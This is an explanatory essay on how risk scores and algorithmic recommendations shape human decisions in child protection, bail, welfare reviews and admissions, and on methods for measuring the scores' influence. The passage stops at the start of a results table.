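# How human and algorithmic decisions become entangled in institutions

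## What a decision shared between a person and an algorithm is

Courts, child-protection agencies, hospitals, lenders and employers often divide a decision between a computer program and a person. The program assesses the case from recorded data and produces a number or a category. The person, who has formal authority over the decision, considers this output with the rest of the file and then decides. Economists, computer scientists, lawyers and sociologists study this arrangement.

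### A call to a child-protection hotline

Suppose a teacher calls a hotline because she suspects that a pupil's parents neglect him. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, describe what happens next in a large Colorado county where they ran a randomised trial of a scoring tool. A hotline worker writes down the allegation. The following weekday morning, a team of about five social workers reviews the report. One member looks up the family's history in the agency's databases, another keeps notes in a shared document, and someone reads the allegation aloud. Then someone, usually the supervisor, opens the tool. The screen shows a number from 1 to 20 for each child, with the highest number in the household most prominent. The team talks until everyone agrees either to send an investigator ("screen in") or not to ("screen out"). It screens in about 30 percent of reports, and many of the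 families it screens out never learn that anybody reported them. The county records the notes, the decision and whatever an investigator later finds.

The number on the screen is a *score*, a number or category that an algorithm assigns to a case, usually to estimate how likely some outcome is. Here the outcome is removal from the home into foster care within two years. A score of 1 means a probability below 0.5 percent, a 15 means 14 percent and a 20 means 48 percent, so the probability rises much faster near the top of the scale. The developers fitted the model to about 500,000 Colorado records from 2010 to 2014. It uses several hundred facts, but not the allegation that the team has just heard, and most of its predictive power comes from the household's past dealings with child protection. The model ranks cases usefully but makes many mistakes. If we pick at random one child whom the agency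 later removed and one whom it did not, the first will have the higher score about 76 times in 100.

The Colorado team gets only a score. The hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a similar tool since August 2016, according to the county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. That tool also proposes an action. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes county guidelines that strongly encourage an investigation for the highest-scoring cases. An action the tool proposes is a *recommendation*, and the score at which the proposal changes is the *cut-off*. People, rather than the model, choose the cut-off. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) summarises work by the economist Alex Albright, who arranges decision systems along a line from people deciding with no algorithm to a rule settling the case by itself. Colorado's score and Allegheny's score with a recommendation lie between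 the two ends.

The *reviewer* is the person who sees the tool's output and has formal authority over the decision, though in Colorado the reviewer is a whole team. An *override* is a decision by the reviewer that departs from the recommendation. The *adherence rate* is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives an adherence rate of 61 percent for the reports that the tool marked for automatic screen-in between December 2016 and November 2018. The mark is a default that staff can override.

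An adherence rate counts how often people's decisions match an algorithm's output, whatever the reason for the match. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) obtained transcripts of real screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams opened the risk score only after a first discussion. When the score fitted what they already thought, they said it "sounds about right" and went on to the next family. Such matches raise the adherence rate even though the score didn't change the decision.

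### Why a good prediction is not yet a good decision

Some notation helps from here on. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, devised it for a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, and it fits the hotline equally well. Call the outcome *Y*: a new arrest, a missed court date, a child's removal. Call the recorded facts *X*. The algorithm's prediction is then

f(X)

and the reviewer's prediction is

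g(X, U, ε).

*U* is *private information*, the facts about a case that the reviewer can see and the algorithm cannot. The last term, ε, is *noise*. It includes cues that attract attention but carry little or no information, such as a defendant's demeanour, and disturbances such as the judge's fatigue. The functions f and g are the two ways of turning information into a prediction, and they can differ even when the information is the same. *D* is the decision.

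At the hotline, U includes the allegation itself and what the workers know about people. In one Douglas County case, workers thought a score was too high because it counted old allegations against a parent with whom the child did not spend the night. The child was now living part of the time with a new step-parent. U should improve the reviewer's prediction and ε makes it worse, but the two can feel alike to the reviewer. For example, a custody dispute may be a good reason to doubt a caller, or it may just make a truthful caller sound bitter.

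The decision D is not a prediction. A judge may sentence someone for deterrence or retribution as well as safety, and a social worker may want similar families to receive similar treatment. Even a team that cared only about preventing harm could not determine its decision from the score alone.

Y is a stand-in for harm to a child. The Colorado developers chose removal because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own files, but removal involves discretion, and a child can come to harm without being removed. How high a risk is also differs from how much an intervention would lower it. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) points out that the decision to investigate can itself affect the chance of the predicted outcome. In Douglas County, workers defended four screen-outs by saying that a social worker was already in touch with the family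 or that someone had already referred the parents to a substance-abuse counsellor. For such a family, a high score may have been accurate and a new investigation may still have been of little use.

The decision to investigate also depends on the burden of an investigation. Allegheny's hotlines record 15,000 calls a year, and *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that the county cannot investigate them all and that an investigation is a burden on the family. Let C be the total burden of an investigation, B the value of the harm it averts and p the probability of that harm. If investigations always worked, a team should investigate whenever p × B is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/B. Suppose a child has a score of 15, which corresponds to a probability of 14 percent. Someone who thinks the harm is ten times as bad as an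 investigation has a cut-off of 10 percent and would investigate, while someone who thinks it is four times as bad has a cut-off of 25 percent and would not. They agree on the prediction, so more data would not resolve their disagreement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical.

Finally, the law imposes duties based on facts that the score leaves out. Grimon and Mills give two examples from the workers' training. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history with the agency and so probably has a low score. A child with a long history will probably score high, but the team should not investigate if the new allegation does not legally amount to abuse or neglect.

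### From parole tables to point scales

The practice is about a century old. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which prisoners would succeed on release. He picked 21 factors, scored each man 0 or 1 on every factor, and added up the scores. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that of 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one failed on parole, and of 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess also compared his method with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. Predictions of success were right 85 and 80 percent of the time for the two psychiatrists and 86 percent for Burgess's method. Predictions of a violation were right 30 and 51 percent of the time for the psychiatrists and 51 percent for the method. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the method produced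 a forecast for every man.

Illinois adopted the method within a few years. In the 1930s Laune, in *A Technique for Developing Criteria of Parolability*, reported that the state had employed sociologists to score the male prisoners who came before the parole board. From the start, then, one party computed and another decided. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, call this the first risk assessment adopted to aid parole decisions. They trace its categories to a eugenic view of crime, in which the task was to sort "normals" from people whom nothing could reform. Burgess, for instance, tabulated race or nationality and "social types" such as the hobo. In their view, these origins do not automatically condemn present-day tools but show that somebody chooses what goes into X.

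In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked a general question about such contests: whether a specialist using judgment or a statistical rule predicts better, given the same data and a short list of possible outcomes. He found that the rule was seldom worse and often much better, and later reviews support his finding. Recht cites a 2000 review of 136 predictions, in which mechanical methods did better by about five percentage points or more in 46 percent of comparisons, the two were close in 48 percent, and specialists did clearly better in less than 6 percent.

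Recht argues that the way the contest is set up almost guarantees this result. Imagine 100 prisoners with identical records, of whom 70 will complete parole. A rule that forecasts success for all of them is right 70 times. An expert who knows only the record and forecasts success for 70 and failure for 30 will be right 58 times on average (49 of the successes and 9 of the failures). As long as the future resembles the past and the score is an average, nobody who sees only X can beat the best rule based on X. In the notation above, Meehl's question is how f(X) compares with g(X, ε).

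It leaves out U, as Meehl knew. His example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90 percent. Meehl granted that specialists might notice such things, though he insisted that somebody count how often their exceptions turn out to be right. That is a fair demand, but his finding tells an institution little about how often a reviewer who sees both the score and such facts would be right to depart from the score.

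Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. The version in force from March 2011 had twelve questions, which McKay reproduces. A pending case at the time of the new charge added 7 points, a prior conviction for felony escape added 3, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2. Other answers added further points, up to a maximum of 24. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, and judges saw the category without the number. A defendant with a pending case (7), no settled local address (2), earlier misdemeanour convictions (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) would have scored 13, a moderate risk. One earlier felony conviction would have added a point and made him a high risk. In June 2011 the legislature recommended release without money bail for low and moderate scores and made no recommendation for high ones, so the extra point also meant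 that the judge received no recommendation.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most risk instruments now in use around the world rest on older actuarial methods rather than modern machine learning. They could identify only one working exception in criminal justice, at the Pennsylvania parole board. One likely reason is that the inputs are few and simple: age, criminal record, pending charges and employment. Another is that crude scales predict well. Twenty-five years after Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* presented evidence that even formulas that weight every factor equally, as Burgess's sums did, predict better than clinical intuition.

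### Why institutions keep a person in the process

Agencies are often not allowed to let rules decide alone, even when the rules predict well. For example, it was legally and practically infeasible for Grimon and Mills to include a group of families for whom the algorithm alone would decide.

Legitimacy is a second consideration, and it can encourage or discourage the use of algorithms. Eiermann and colleagues observe that officials hope seemingly objective measures will make intervention in family life more acceptable. But worries about built-in bias have led some American states to hold back from such tools, and Allegheny County is careful to describe its own as supporting professional judgment, not replacing it. Agencies seem to want the number because it appears impartial, and the professional because people can then be assured that somebody has looked at this particular family.

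Someone must also answer for the result. McKay notes that in bail, as in lending, only lenient mistakes come to light. A released defendant may fail to appear, but nobody can observe whether a jailed one would have appeared. Releasing a defendant therefore carries a risk for the decision-maker that detaining one does not. Albright thinks that Kentucky's recommendation shifted some of the blame for a lenient choice from the judge to the legislature. This is an interpretation of judges' behavior, since blame was not measured, but it suggests that a recommendation can matter to a reviewer even when it tells them nothing new about the defendant.

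The remaining reason for having a human reviewer is missing information, written as U in the notation, and it is the only one that gives grounds to expect better decisions. Law, legitimacy and answerability would be reasons to have a reviewer even if she never improved on the score.

### Influence in both directions

An algorithm's score can change a person's decision, but Eiermann and colleagues found that this was rare in Douglas County. Their transcripts cover 207 reports, only some of which came with a score, and they identified two decisions that a high score changed. In one, a team had meant to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a member urged the others to reconsider, since nobody could rule out that the child's cuts came from abuse. In the other, a worker was uneasy about closing an allegation of sexual abuse with a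 score of 20, and the team asked colleagues who already had an open case on the child to take it up.

People also influence the model, but more slowly and in ways the team cannot see. The Colorado model learned from past removals, which were decisions made by people in the same system. When a team sends an investigator today, the visit may prevent a removal that the model would otherwise have predicted correctly. The visit also becomes part of the family's history with the agency, which provides most of the model's predictive power. If the teacher calls again next year, the family's score may be higher partly because the team sent an investigator today.

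## How scores enter the work before anyone decides a case

In Colorado, the team already has the report when it receives the score. Many institutions have more cases than their staff can read, so a tool first picks which files a reviewer will see. People also shape the review through design choices that they make before any case arrives and that apply to every case. They set the cut-off, decide what happens if the reviewer does nothing and how much work it takes to disagree, and arrange the questions on the screen.

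### Choosing the cases that a person will see

Fraud and error in Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare payment for working-age people on low incomes, grew during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began Targeted Case Review, a programme in which agents re-examine claims already being paid. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that the programme grew from seven agents in February 2022 to several thousand by early 2025.

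The agents review claims chosen for them, mostly by simple rules that look for activity, behaviour or circumstances suggesting a higher risk of error. The department also adds some claims at random in case new kinds of error have appeared. In 2026 it disclosed that it was testing a machine-learning model for the same job, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. An official can read a rule and explain why it selected a claim, but it is harder to explain why a model, whose weights come from past cases like those of Colorado's model, ranked one claim above another. The department also plans to keep some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system. Its permanent secretary, Dame Sarah Healey, said it would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

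When an agency ranks its claims by score and reviews as many as its staff can handle, the cut-off depends on staffing rather than on whether the harm an investigation averts justifies its burden. A team that weighs the two has a reason for drawing the line at 10 percent or at 25. If the agency has time for 500 reviews, the cut-off is the score of the 500th claim. When it hires more agents, the cut-off drops, and people whose claims would have fallen below it last year get a request for evidence this year. The figures in DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) fit this pattern. The programme completed 24,180 reviews in its first year and found something wrong in 32 percent of them. Two years later it completed 923,630 and found something wrong in 20 percent. We would expect such a fall if the department reviewed the claims most likely to contain errors first, although its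 methods and the claims themselves also changed in those years.

New York City's Administration for Children's Services has used scores in child protection since 2018. According to a critical feature in the magazine Defector, there are six algorithms, and the earliest estimates the risk that a child will suffer severe harm. It draws on cases from 2013 and 2014 and uses 279 variables, including the mother's age and the family's neighbourhood and past dealings with the agency, even those that ended without any finding against the parents. The agency receives more than 65,000 hotline calls a year and has roughly 50,000 cases open at a time. It says the algorithms only prioritise cases for staff to review.

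More attention from staff can protect a child when a busy caseworker has missed the danger, but it can also bring more officials into a home where they may mistake poverty for neglect. The agency's technical audit found that the original algorithm's results varied substantially between racial and ethnic groups. The agency attributes this partly to real differences and partly to bias. Whichever matters more, some groups get more of the extra attention than others before staff have formed a view of the family.

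### Cut-offs and defaults

For most reports in Allegheny County, staff weigh the score with whatever else they know. Above a cut-off, a report falls into the "mandatory screen-in" category, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it. "Mandatory" is too strong a word, since the county's adherence rate shows that staff often overrode an earlier version of the category. It is a *default*, the result that follows unless somebody acts to change it.

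A cut-off can change who has to make a case, even when the risk is almost the same. Families whose reports score just below and just above it are about equally likely to come to harm, and a worker may have the same mild doubts about both allegations. She can close the lower-scoring report on her own judgment, but the higher-scoring one will be investigated unless she is willing to argue with her supervisor for closing it.

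DWP uses a different kind of default for advances, which new Universal Credit claimants can request if they cannot wait for their first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports that the department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Since May 2022 a machine-learning model has scored the requests. When a score passes a threshold, the department pauses the payment until a caseworker has looked at the request. It approves others automatically. If no caseworker acts, some claimants still get their money, but those above the threshold do not.

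The department takes steps to keep the score from swaying the caseworker. The National Audit Office explains that she does not see the score or know whether the model referred a request, and that her pile includes a control group of other requests. This is a sensible precaution, because she cannot rely on a score she does not see. However, the pause still affects the claimant whatever she concludes, because it begins before she considers the request.

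An agency can also remove an option from a tool, which has the same effect as setting a cut-off that no case can meet. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Risk Classification Assessment could recommend releasing a person from detention until the agency removed that option. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) cites an estimate that the change cut releases by half. If the estimate is right, officers could evidently still release people without the tool's recommendation, but did so much less often.

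### Making disagreement more work than agreement

In Allegheny, the need for supervisor approval burdens the worker as well as affecting the family, because she must find the supervisor and explain herself. Other systems add paperwork. Officials using IPIC, a UK Home Office tool that makes recommendations in immigration cases, must reportedly explain themselves when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. That account is second-hand, so IPIC is more useful as an example of the design than as evidence of its effects.

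When officials must write an explanation for each recommendation they reject, the time this takes can limit how many they reject, even if they don't trust the tool at all. Suppose an official has 40 cases and eight hours, and reads each file for ten minutes. Reading takes 400 of her 480 minutes. If each explanation takes another ten minutes, she has time for eight rejections. On a day when she disagrees with twelve recommendations, she must read faster, stay late or accept four of them anyway.

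Making people write down why they depart from a recommendation has some value. Without a record of the reasons, nobody can carry out the count of exceptions that Meehl asked for, or learn much from it. The extra step may also discourage careless overrides, which is useful if the tool is usually right. But neither aim requires letting people accept a recommendation without explanation. An agency could ask for a sentence of explanation in every case, or in a random selection of both acceptances and rejections. As it is, an acceptance without reasons looks the same in the file whether the official studied the case for an hour or clicked after a second.

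The extra work can also protect the person whose case it is. DWP has contracted out many of its claim reviews to a company, TP, whose agents have no authority to make decisions on the department's behalf. If a review finds something that requires a decision about entitlement, the agent must hand the case to DWP staff. A review that finds nothing wrong needs no handover. Most claimants would presumably prefer that the extra step be required for changing a payment rather than for leaving it alone.

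### Software that fixes the order of reasoning

A tool can steer a case without estimating anything. In the United States, examiners who make the initial determination on a claim for disability benefits must use the Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT. Federal regulations give them five questions to take in order:

1. Is the claimant doing substantial paid work?
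2. Is the impairment severe?
3. Does it match or equal one on an official list?
4. Can the claimant still do his earlier work?
5. Can he do any other work?

eCAT presents this sequence as a series of screens with required fields. From the answers it generates a standard document, the Disability Determination Explanation, which becomes the agency's official account of the decision. Administrative law judges and federal courts read that document if the claimant challenges the result.

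The five questions come from the regulations, not the software. Talbert, a data scientist and Army Reserve officer, is concerned with finer details: when each piece of evidence comes up, which options a screen offers, and the form in which an examiner can state a reason. His example involves the agency's medical-vocational rules, which combine a claimant's capacity for work with age, education and experience to reach a finding. In version 9.0 of eCAT, the agency reconfigured the software, without changing the regulation, so that examiners could no longer inadvertently let one of these rules, Rule 204.00, direct a determination.

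This example supports Talbert's criticism less than he would like. If examiners had been applying the rule by mistake, blocking it made their decisions more faithful to the law. He doesn't say how many claims came out differently, and he concedes that the immigration tool, which lost an entire outcome, is the stronger case. Required fields may even help claimants by making hurried examiners consider evidence they would otherwise skip.

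Talbert's argument about the record is better. An examiner might leave out a lawful line of reasoning because eCAT has no convenient place for it, and the software would still produce an explanation that looks complete. A judge reading that explanation cannot tell whether the examiner considered the argument and rejected it or never had anywhere to put it, and the claimant can hardly dispute a reason the examiner never gave. Agencies can reply that eCAT only organises decisions that examiners make one at a time, and this is surely true of much of what it does. Talbert therefore excludes changes such as a new screen layout and limits his complaint to systems that officials must use, that restrict lawful lines of reasoning across many cases, and that produce the record on which courts rely.

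### When an early step settles the case

Several legal systems restrict a *solely automated decision*, one that software makes without meaningful human involvement. The best-known rule is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, explain why checking only for a person at the end of the process can misapply the rule when there are several stages, some automated and some manual.

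The simplest difficulty is that an early stage can rule out outcomes that a later stage might have produced. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and software passes 50 of them to a manager, who chooses whom to hire. However carefully she reads those 50 applications, she decides nothing about the other 950 people because she never sees their applications.

A process can also involve people adequately in general and still be automatic for some of those it affects. A bank might have staff consider every loan application except the lowest-scoring tenth, which its software rejects. A regulator who sampled the bank's decisions would find that staff had considered nine in ten of them, but applicants in the lowest tenth would have had no human consideration at all. DWP's advances are a benign example, since the people who get no human attention are those who get their money at once.

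Binns and Veale also ask where in such a process the decision lies. With an advance, it might be the score, the pause in payment or the caseworker's conclusion, which fall on different days and affect different numbers of people. It is also hard to judge whether a step is significant. Selection for a benefit review can lead to the loss of a payment but usually does not. The selection is significant for everyone the tool picks if we judge it by what it could lead to, but only for some if we judge it by what actually follows, and nobody can say for whom until the review is over. Binns and Veale worry more broadly that attention to the last step distracts from the earlier ones, where much of the decision may already have been made.

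### Whether selection is a decision

Agencies generally say that selecting a case for review is not a decision about it. A DWP spokesperson told IBTimes UK that its staff will always make the decisions on selected cases. New York's agency uses a similar argument to explain why its algorithms need no public oversight. DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* makes the same argument about accounts that banks will flag under new powers, where a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing". The argument has some force. A selected claimant has lost no entitlement, the reviewer may find in the claimant's favour, and an agency that cannot examine everyone needs some way to choose cases.

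In an invented example, an agency has 10,000 claims, of which 400 are wrong. Its tool sends 500 claims to review, and 100 of those are wrong.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to review | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Not sent | 300 | 9,200 | 9,500 |
| All claims | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

If the reviewer makes no mistakes, she finds all 100 wrong claims among the 500 she receives and clears the 400 claimants whose claims were correct. The agencies' argument is fairly sound for these 500 people, because a person decided what each of them should receive. Payments to the other 9,500 continue unchanged without a person having decided that for any of them, and no one sees the 300 wrong claims in this group.

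The reviewer makes no mistakes, yet the process finds only a quarter of the errors. In general the number found is

N × q × r

where N is the number of claims sent to review, q is the share of those that are wrong and r is the share of wrong claims that the reviewer recognises. Here that is 500 × 0.2 × 1, or 100. A careless reviewer who missed one error in five would find 80. A better tool, one that put 200 wrong claims among the 500, would let the perfect reviewer find 200. No amount of training could do as much for her, since r is already 1.

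If the agency picked 500 claims at random, about 20 would be wrong. The tool in the example finds five times as many errors and troubles 400 claimants whose claims are correct, instead of 480. That is a strong reason to use it. But the selection still helps decide how claimants are treated, and if anything, the better a tool sorts claims, the more their treatment depends on the sorting.

Escaping review can also harm claimants. DWP counts a claim as incorrect whether it pays too little or too much. Some of the 300 people whose claims nobody reviews may be underpaid every month, while others are running up debts that the agency will eventually want repaid.

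Selection puts each of the 400 through a Targeted Case Review. The claimant has two weeks to supply the evidence that the agent asks for, mostly online, and then answers questions by telephone. If he misses the deadline, DWP may suspend his payment, so a person with a correct claim can temporarily lose money because the rules selected him and he responded too slowly. DWP stresses that these reviews are not fraud investigations, and the National Audit Office reports that agents can send reminders, telephone beforehand if they are worried about a claimant's welfare, and pause the review if he is in hospital. Welfare organisations nevertheless told the auditors that the department asks for a great deal of information, and questioned whether it needs it all. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), which draws on interviews with 22 claimants who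 had been through a review, concludes that the scheme raises significant questions about how the department can maintain a fair process.

The real programme has similar proportions to the invented one. By March 2025 it had completed 1,149,940 reviews and found 243,600 incorrect claims, or 21 percent, which leaves about 906,000 reviews of claims that were in order. If each of those took the claimant three hours, which is a plausible guess, claimants spent about 2.7 million hours on them, which the department's accounts don't record. DWP credits the programme with savings of £1,168 million, including overpayments that it estimates would otherwise have continued, and the auditors put the cost at about £358 million. That is roughly £1,000 saved and £310 spent per review. A reasonable person could think this worth the claimants' trouble, but would still have to admit that the selection caused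 it.

Some groups bear more of the burden than others. DWP compared how often its advances model referred people's requests with how often caseworkers then confirmed fraud, and found that the model over-referred claimants aged 45 and above and people who were not UK nationals. Caseworkers approve legitimate requests after a median delay of one day, but the claimant must first find additional evidence. The department had enough data to examine only one of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law, which was age. The IMA (2026), a public body that monitors the rights of European citizens in the UK, took up reports that machine learning had made suspensions more likely for particular groups. It could not publish details of the department's response because some of the information was classified.

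It is also unclear how much the selection rules for Targeted Case Review improve on chance. In 2024–25 reviewers found errors in 20 percent of the claims they examined, while the random sample that the department uses for its annual statistics contained errors in 24 percent. The department says that the sample counts any discrepancy of 10p or more, whereas reviewers look for larger sums, and that targeting raises the share of claims with errors by about 12 percentage points. If that gain applied to 2024–25, reviews of randomly chosen claims would have found errors in about 8 percent, which would mean that reviews do not pick up two thirds of the errors in the statistical sample. This is possible, but the published totals are not enough to confirm it. To test the 2026 model, the department could give agents a mix of model-selected and randomly chosen claims without telling them which were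 which, and count errors in both by the same standard. It already does something similar with advances, where it found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group.

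## How to tell whether a score changed a decision

The adherence rate, the share of final decisions that match a tool's recommendations, is the easiest thing to measure because the institution already logs it. But the log doesn't show how much the tool influenced those decisions, since it has no record of what reviewers would have decided on their own. Suppose the final decision matches the recommendation in 920 of 1,000 cases, or 92 percent. If the same reviewers would have made the recommended decision in 920 cases without the tool, there is no sign of net influence. If they would have made it in only 700, the tool raised agreement by 22 percentage points. The log would show 920 matches and 80 overrides either way, so it can't establish that reviewers rubber-stamp the tool, as a critic may conclude, or that they find it useful, as the agency may conclude.

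Even if we knew the unaided figure, we would learn only the net effect. A tool might win reviewers over in 50 cases and put them off in 50 others, which would leave the total at 920. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) defines a measure that catches both kinds of change. The *switching rate* is

S = P(Ŷ_HA ≠ Ŷ_H)

where Ŷ_H is the person's decision alone and Ŷ_HA is her decision with the tool's help. In this example S is 10 percent although the net effect is zero. For yes-or-no decisions with a right answer, S equals the share she gets right alone, plus the share she gets right with help, minus twice the share she gets right both ways. If those shares are 70, 80 and 65 percent, the tool changes 20 percent of her decisions: it corrects 15 in every 100 and spoils 5.

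A rise of 22 points can also understate how readily reviewers give way. They already agreed with the tool in 700 cases, so it could change their decisions only in the other 300. It changed 220 of those, or 73 percent. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, call this *responsiveness*, the probability that a judge follows a recommendation that differs from her default decision. To calculate any of these quantities, we need evidence of what reviewers would have decided without the output.

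### Recording a judgment before and after

One way to tell whether a score changed a reviewer's decision is to ask her for a decision, show her the score and ask again. Most laboratory studies use this method. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty of the papers used this method, and 20 recruited novices, so there is little evidence of how the method works with professionals.

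Recording each decision before and after the score is seen shows which decisions changed and in which direction. The teams in Douglas County worked in nearly this way, opening the risk score only after a first discussion, so researchers could identify the two decisions that a high score changed. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that we cannot infer whether someone relied on the advice when their first decision already agreed with it. A doctor who plans to send a patient home and then sees a low score may stop looking for reasons to keep him, in which case the score has affected her work even though her decision is the same.

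Asking people for an answer before they see the score also changes the task. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes this as an advantage, since people who have made their own prediction are less likely to rely on the recommendation alone. That is reasonable in an experiment, but in a busy office where people open the score first, they may never form an independent view. People who have just written down an answer may also be reluctant to abandon it. The method could therefore underestimate the tool's influence in ordinary use.

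### Showing the score in some cases only

A researcher can randomise whether a reviewer sees the score for each case, without otherwise changing her routine. With enough cases, the two groups will be alike on average, so a difference in decisions is the effect of making the score available. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses such a comparison to estimate how often people accept advice when nobody recorded their first answers. If 40 percent of unaided people disagree with the advice on a case, and 10 percent of advised people do, the advice has reduced disagreement by 30 of the 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 75 percent. The method records zero acceptance when advice makes people disagree more, so it does not distinguish this from people ignoring the advice.

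The Colorado trial randomly assigned households to two groups. Screening teams could open the score for families in one group but not for families in the other. Families stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. Grimon and Mills found that teams had written the score in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where one was available. The trial therefore measures the effect of having access to the score, which some teams did not use.

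Grimon and Mills's study shows that a score can change decisions without changing the adherence rate. With or without access to the score, teams investigated high-scoring families about as often as low-scoring ones, and the total number of investigations stayed about the same. But access changed which families they investigated. Investigators found an injury in about 6 percent of the children they were sent to see when teams lacked the score and 11 percent when teams had it, a difference of 5.1 points (95 percent interval roughly 1 to 9). Teams with access also referred more often in their notes to siblings, custody and whether a problem was new or old. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers some of the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could think about what the new allegation meant in light of it. The notes fit this explanation but cannot prove it.

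In trials like this one, the same people handle cases with and without a score, which can distort the result. Raji and Liu argue that people like to decide consistently, so a judge who sees a score in only half her cases may never make it part of her routine. In one of their models, responsiveness is

J = b + a × (share of her cases that come with a score)

where b is her baseline responsiveness and a is how much exposure adds to it. Let b be 0.2 and a be 0.4, and suppose that in 30 of every 100 cases the tool recommends detention where she would release, and never the reverse. If every file came with a score, J would be 0.6 and the tool would add 18 detentions per 100 cases. In a trial that shows the score half the time, J is 0.4 and the tool adds 12 per 100 cases that have a score. The trial would understate the effect of full adoption by a third. If frequent high-risk warnings wear her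 out instead, a trial with half as many warnings will overstate it.

Raji and Liu simulated these effects with data from a pretrial randomised trial that had a single judge. When they changed how the scores were distributed among imaginary judges, the estimated effect changed by up to tenfold for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. Because these figures depend on assumed behaviour, they show only that the problem could be large. The proposed remedy is to randomise judges as well as cases, so that some judges always see the score and others never do. This requires many judges, because with only two, a difference in their decisions might arise because one is harsher. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found no sign that the tool affected families whose scores stayed hidden, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect.

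### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

If an agency will not hide the score from anyone, researchers may still be able to compare defendants who score just below and just above the cut-off. These defendants are nearly alike but receive different recommendations, so if decisions change abruptly at the cut-off, the recommendation is probably the reason. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity design*.

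Suppose, with invented results for Kentucky's scale, that judges release without money bail 66 percent of defendants who score 11, 64 percent at 12, 62 percent at 13 and 48 percent at 14. If the trend had continued, the rate at 14 would be 60 percent, so the abrupt part of the fall is 12 percentage points. We could not attribute all of it to the missing recommendation, because at 14 the judge also sees "high" instead of "moderate". Because scores are in whole points, the fourteenth point may also come from a felony conviction, which a judge would care about anyway. And if the official who fills in the form can choose whether an address counts as settled, she can keep a defendant she sympathizes with below 14.

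Grimon and Mills note that designs of this kind identify effects only at the cut-off. We could infer little from the 12 points about a defendant with a score of 3, for whom the recommendation to release may just match what any judge would do. We also couldn't use them to detect an influence that is the same on both sides of the cut-off, such as a judge reading every file less carefully because she knows a tool has scored it.

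### Randomising which score the reviewer sees

A researcher could measure how much the score itself matters by showing officials favorable scores for some people and unfavorable scores for others, but that would mean knowingly harming the second group. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided this by using two models that were about equally accurate but often disagreed about individuals. They ran the experiment at a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle, when many applicants no longer had to submit test scores.

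Both models predicted whether the university would admit an applicant, using school records, essays, activities and personal characteristics. One was trained on the previous year's regular applications and the other on the previous two years'. On one set of past applications, each ranked a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one about 87 or 88 times in 100. Admissions officers saw the scores as deciles, ten equal-sized bands numbered 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different deciles for 73.2 percent of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment. The average gap was about one and a half deciles. For each applicant, a random draw determined which model's decile appeared beside the file, and the officers did not know which model it came from.

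The quantity they estimated is *algorithmic sensitivity*. Let Y_i(a) be 1 if applicant i would be admitted when officers see score a, and 0 otherwise. For a more favourable score a^H and a less favourable score a^L,

AS(a^H, a^L) = E[Y_i(a^H) − Y_i(a^L)]

where E is the average over applicants. If officers would admit 40 percent of a group after seeing the higher score and 30 percent after seeing the lower, AS is 0.10, or 10 percentage points. The definition does not require a correct decision, which suits admissions, where people can reasonably disagree about who deserves a place. Nobody can observe both Y_i(a^H) and Y_i(a^L) for one applicant, but the random draw makes those whose higher score appeared comparable with those whose lower score did. Only the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed contribute to the estimate. The intervals below follow from the published standard errors.

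| | Applicants | Admitted, higher score shown | Admitted, lower score shown | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
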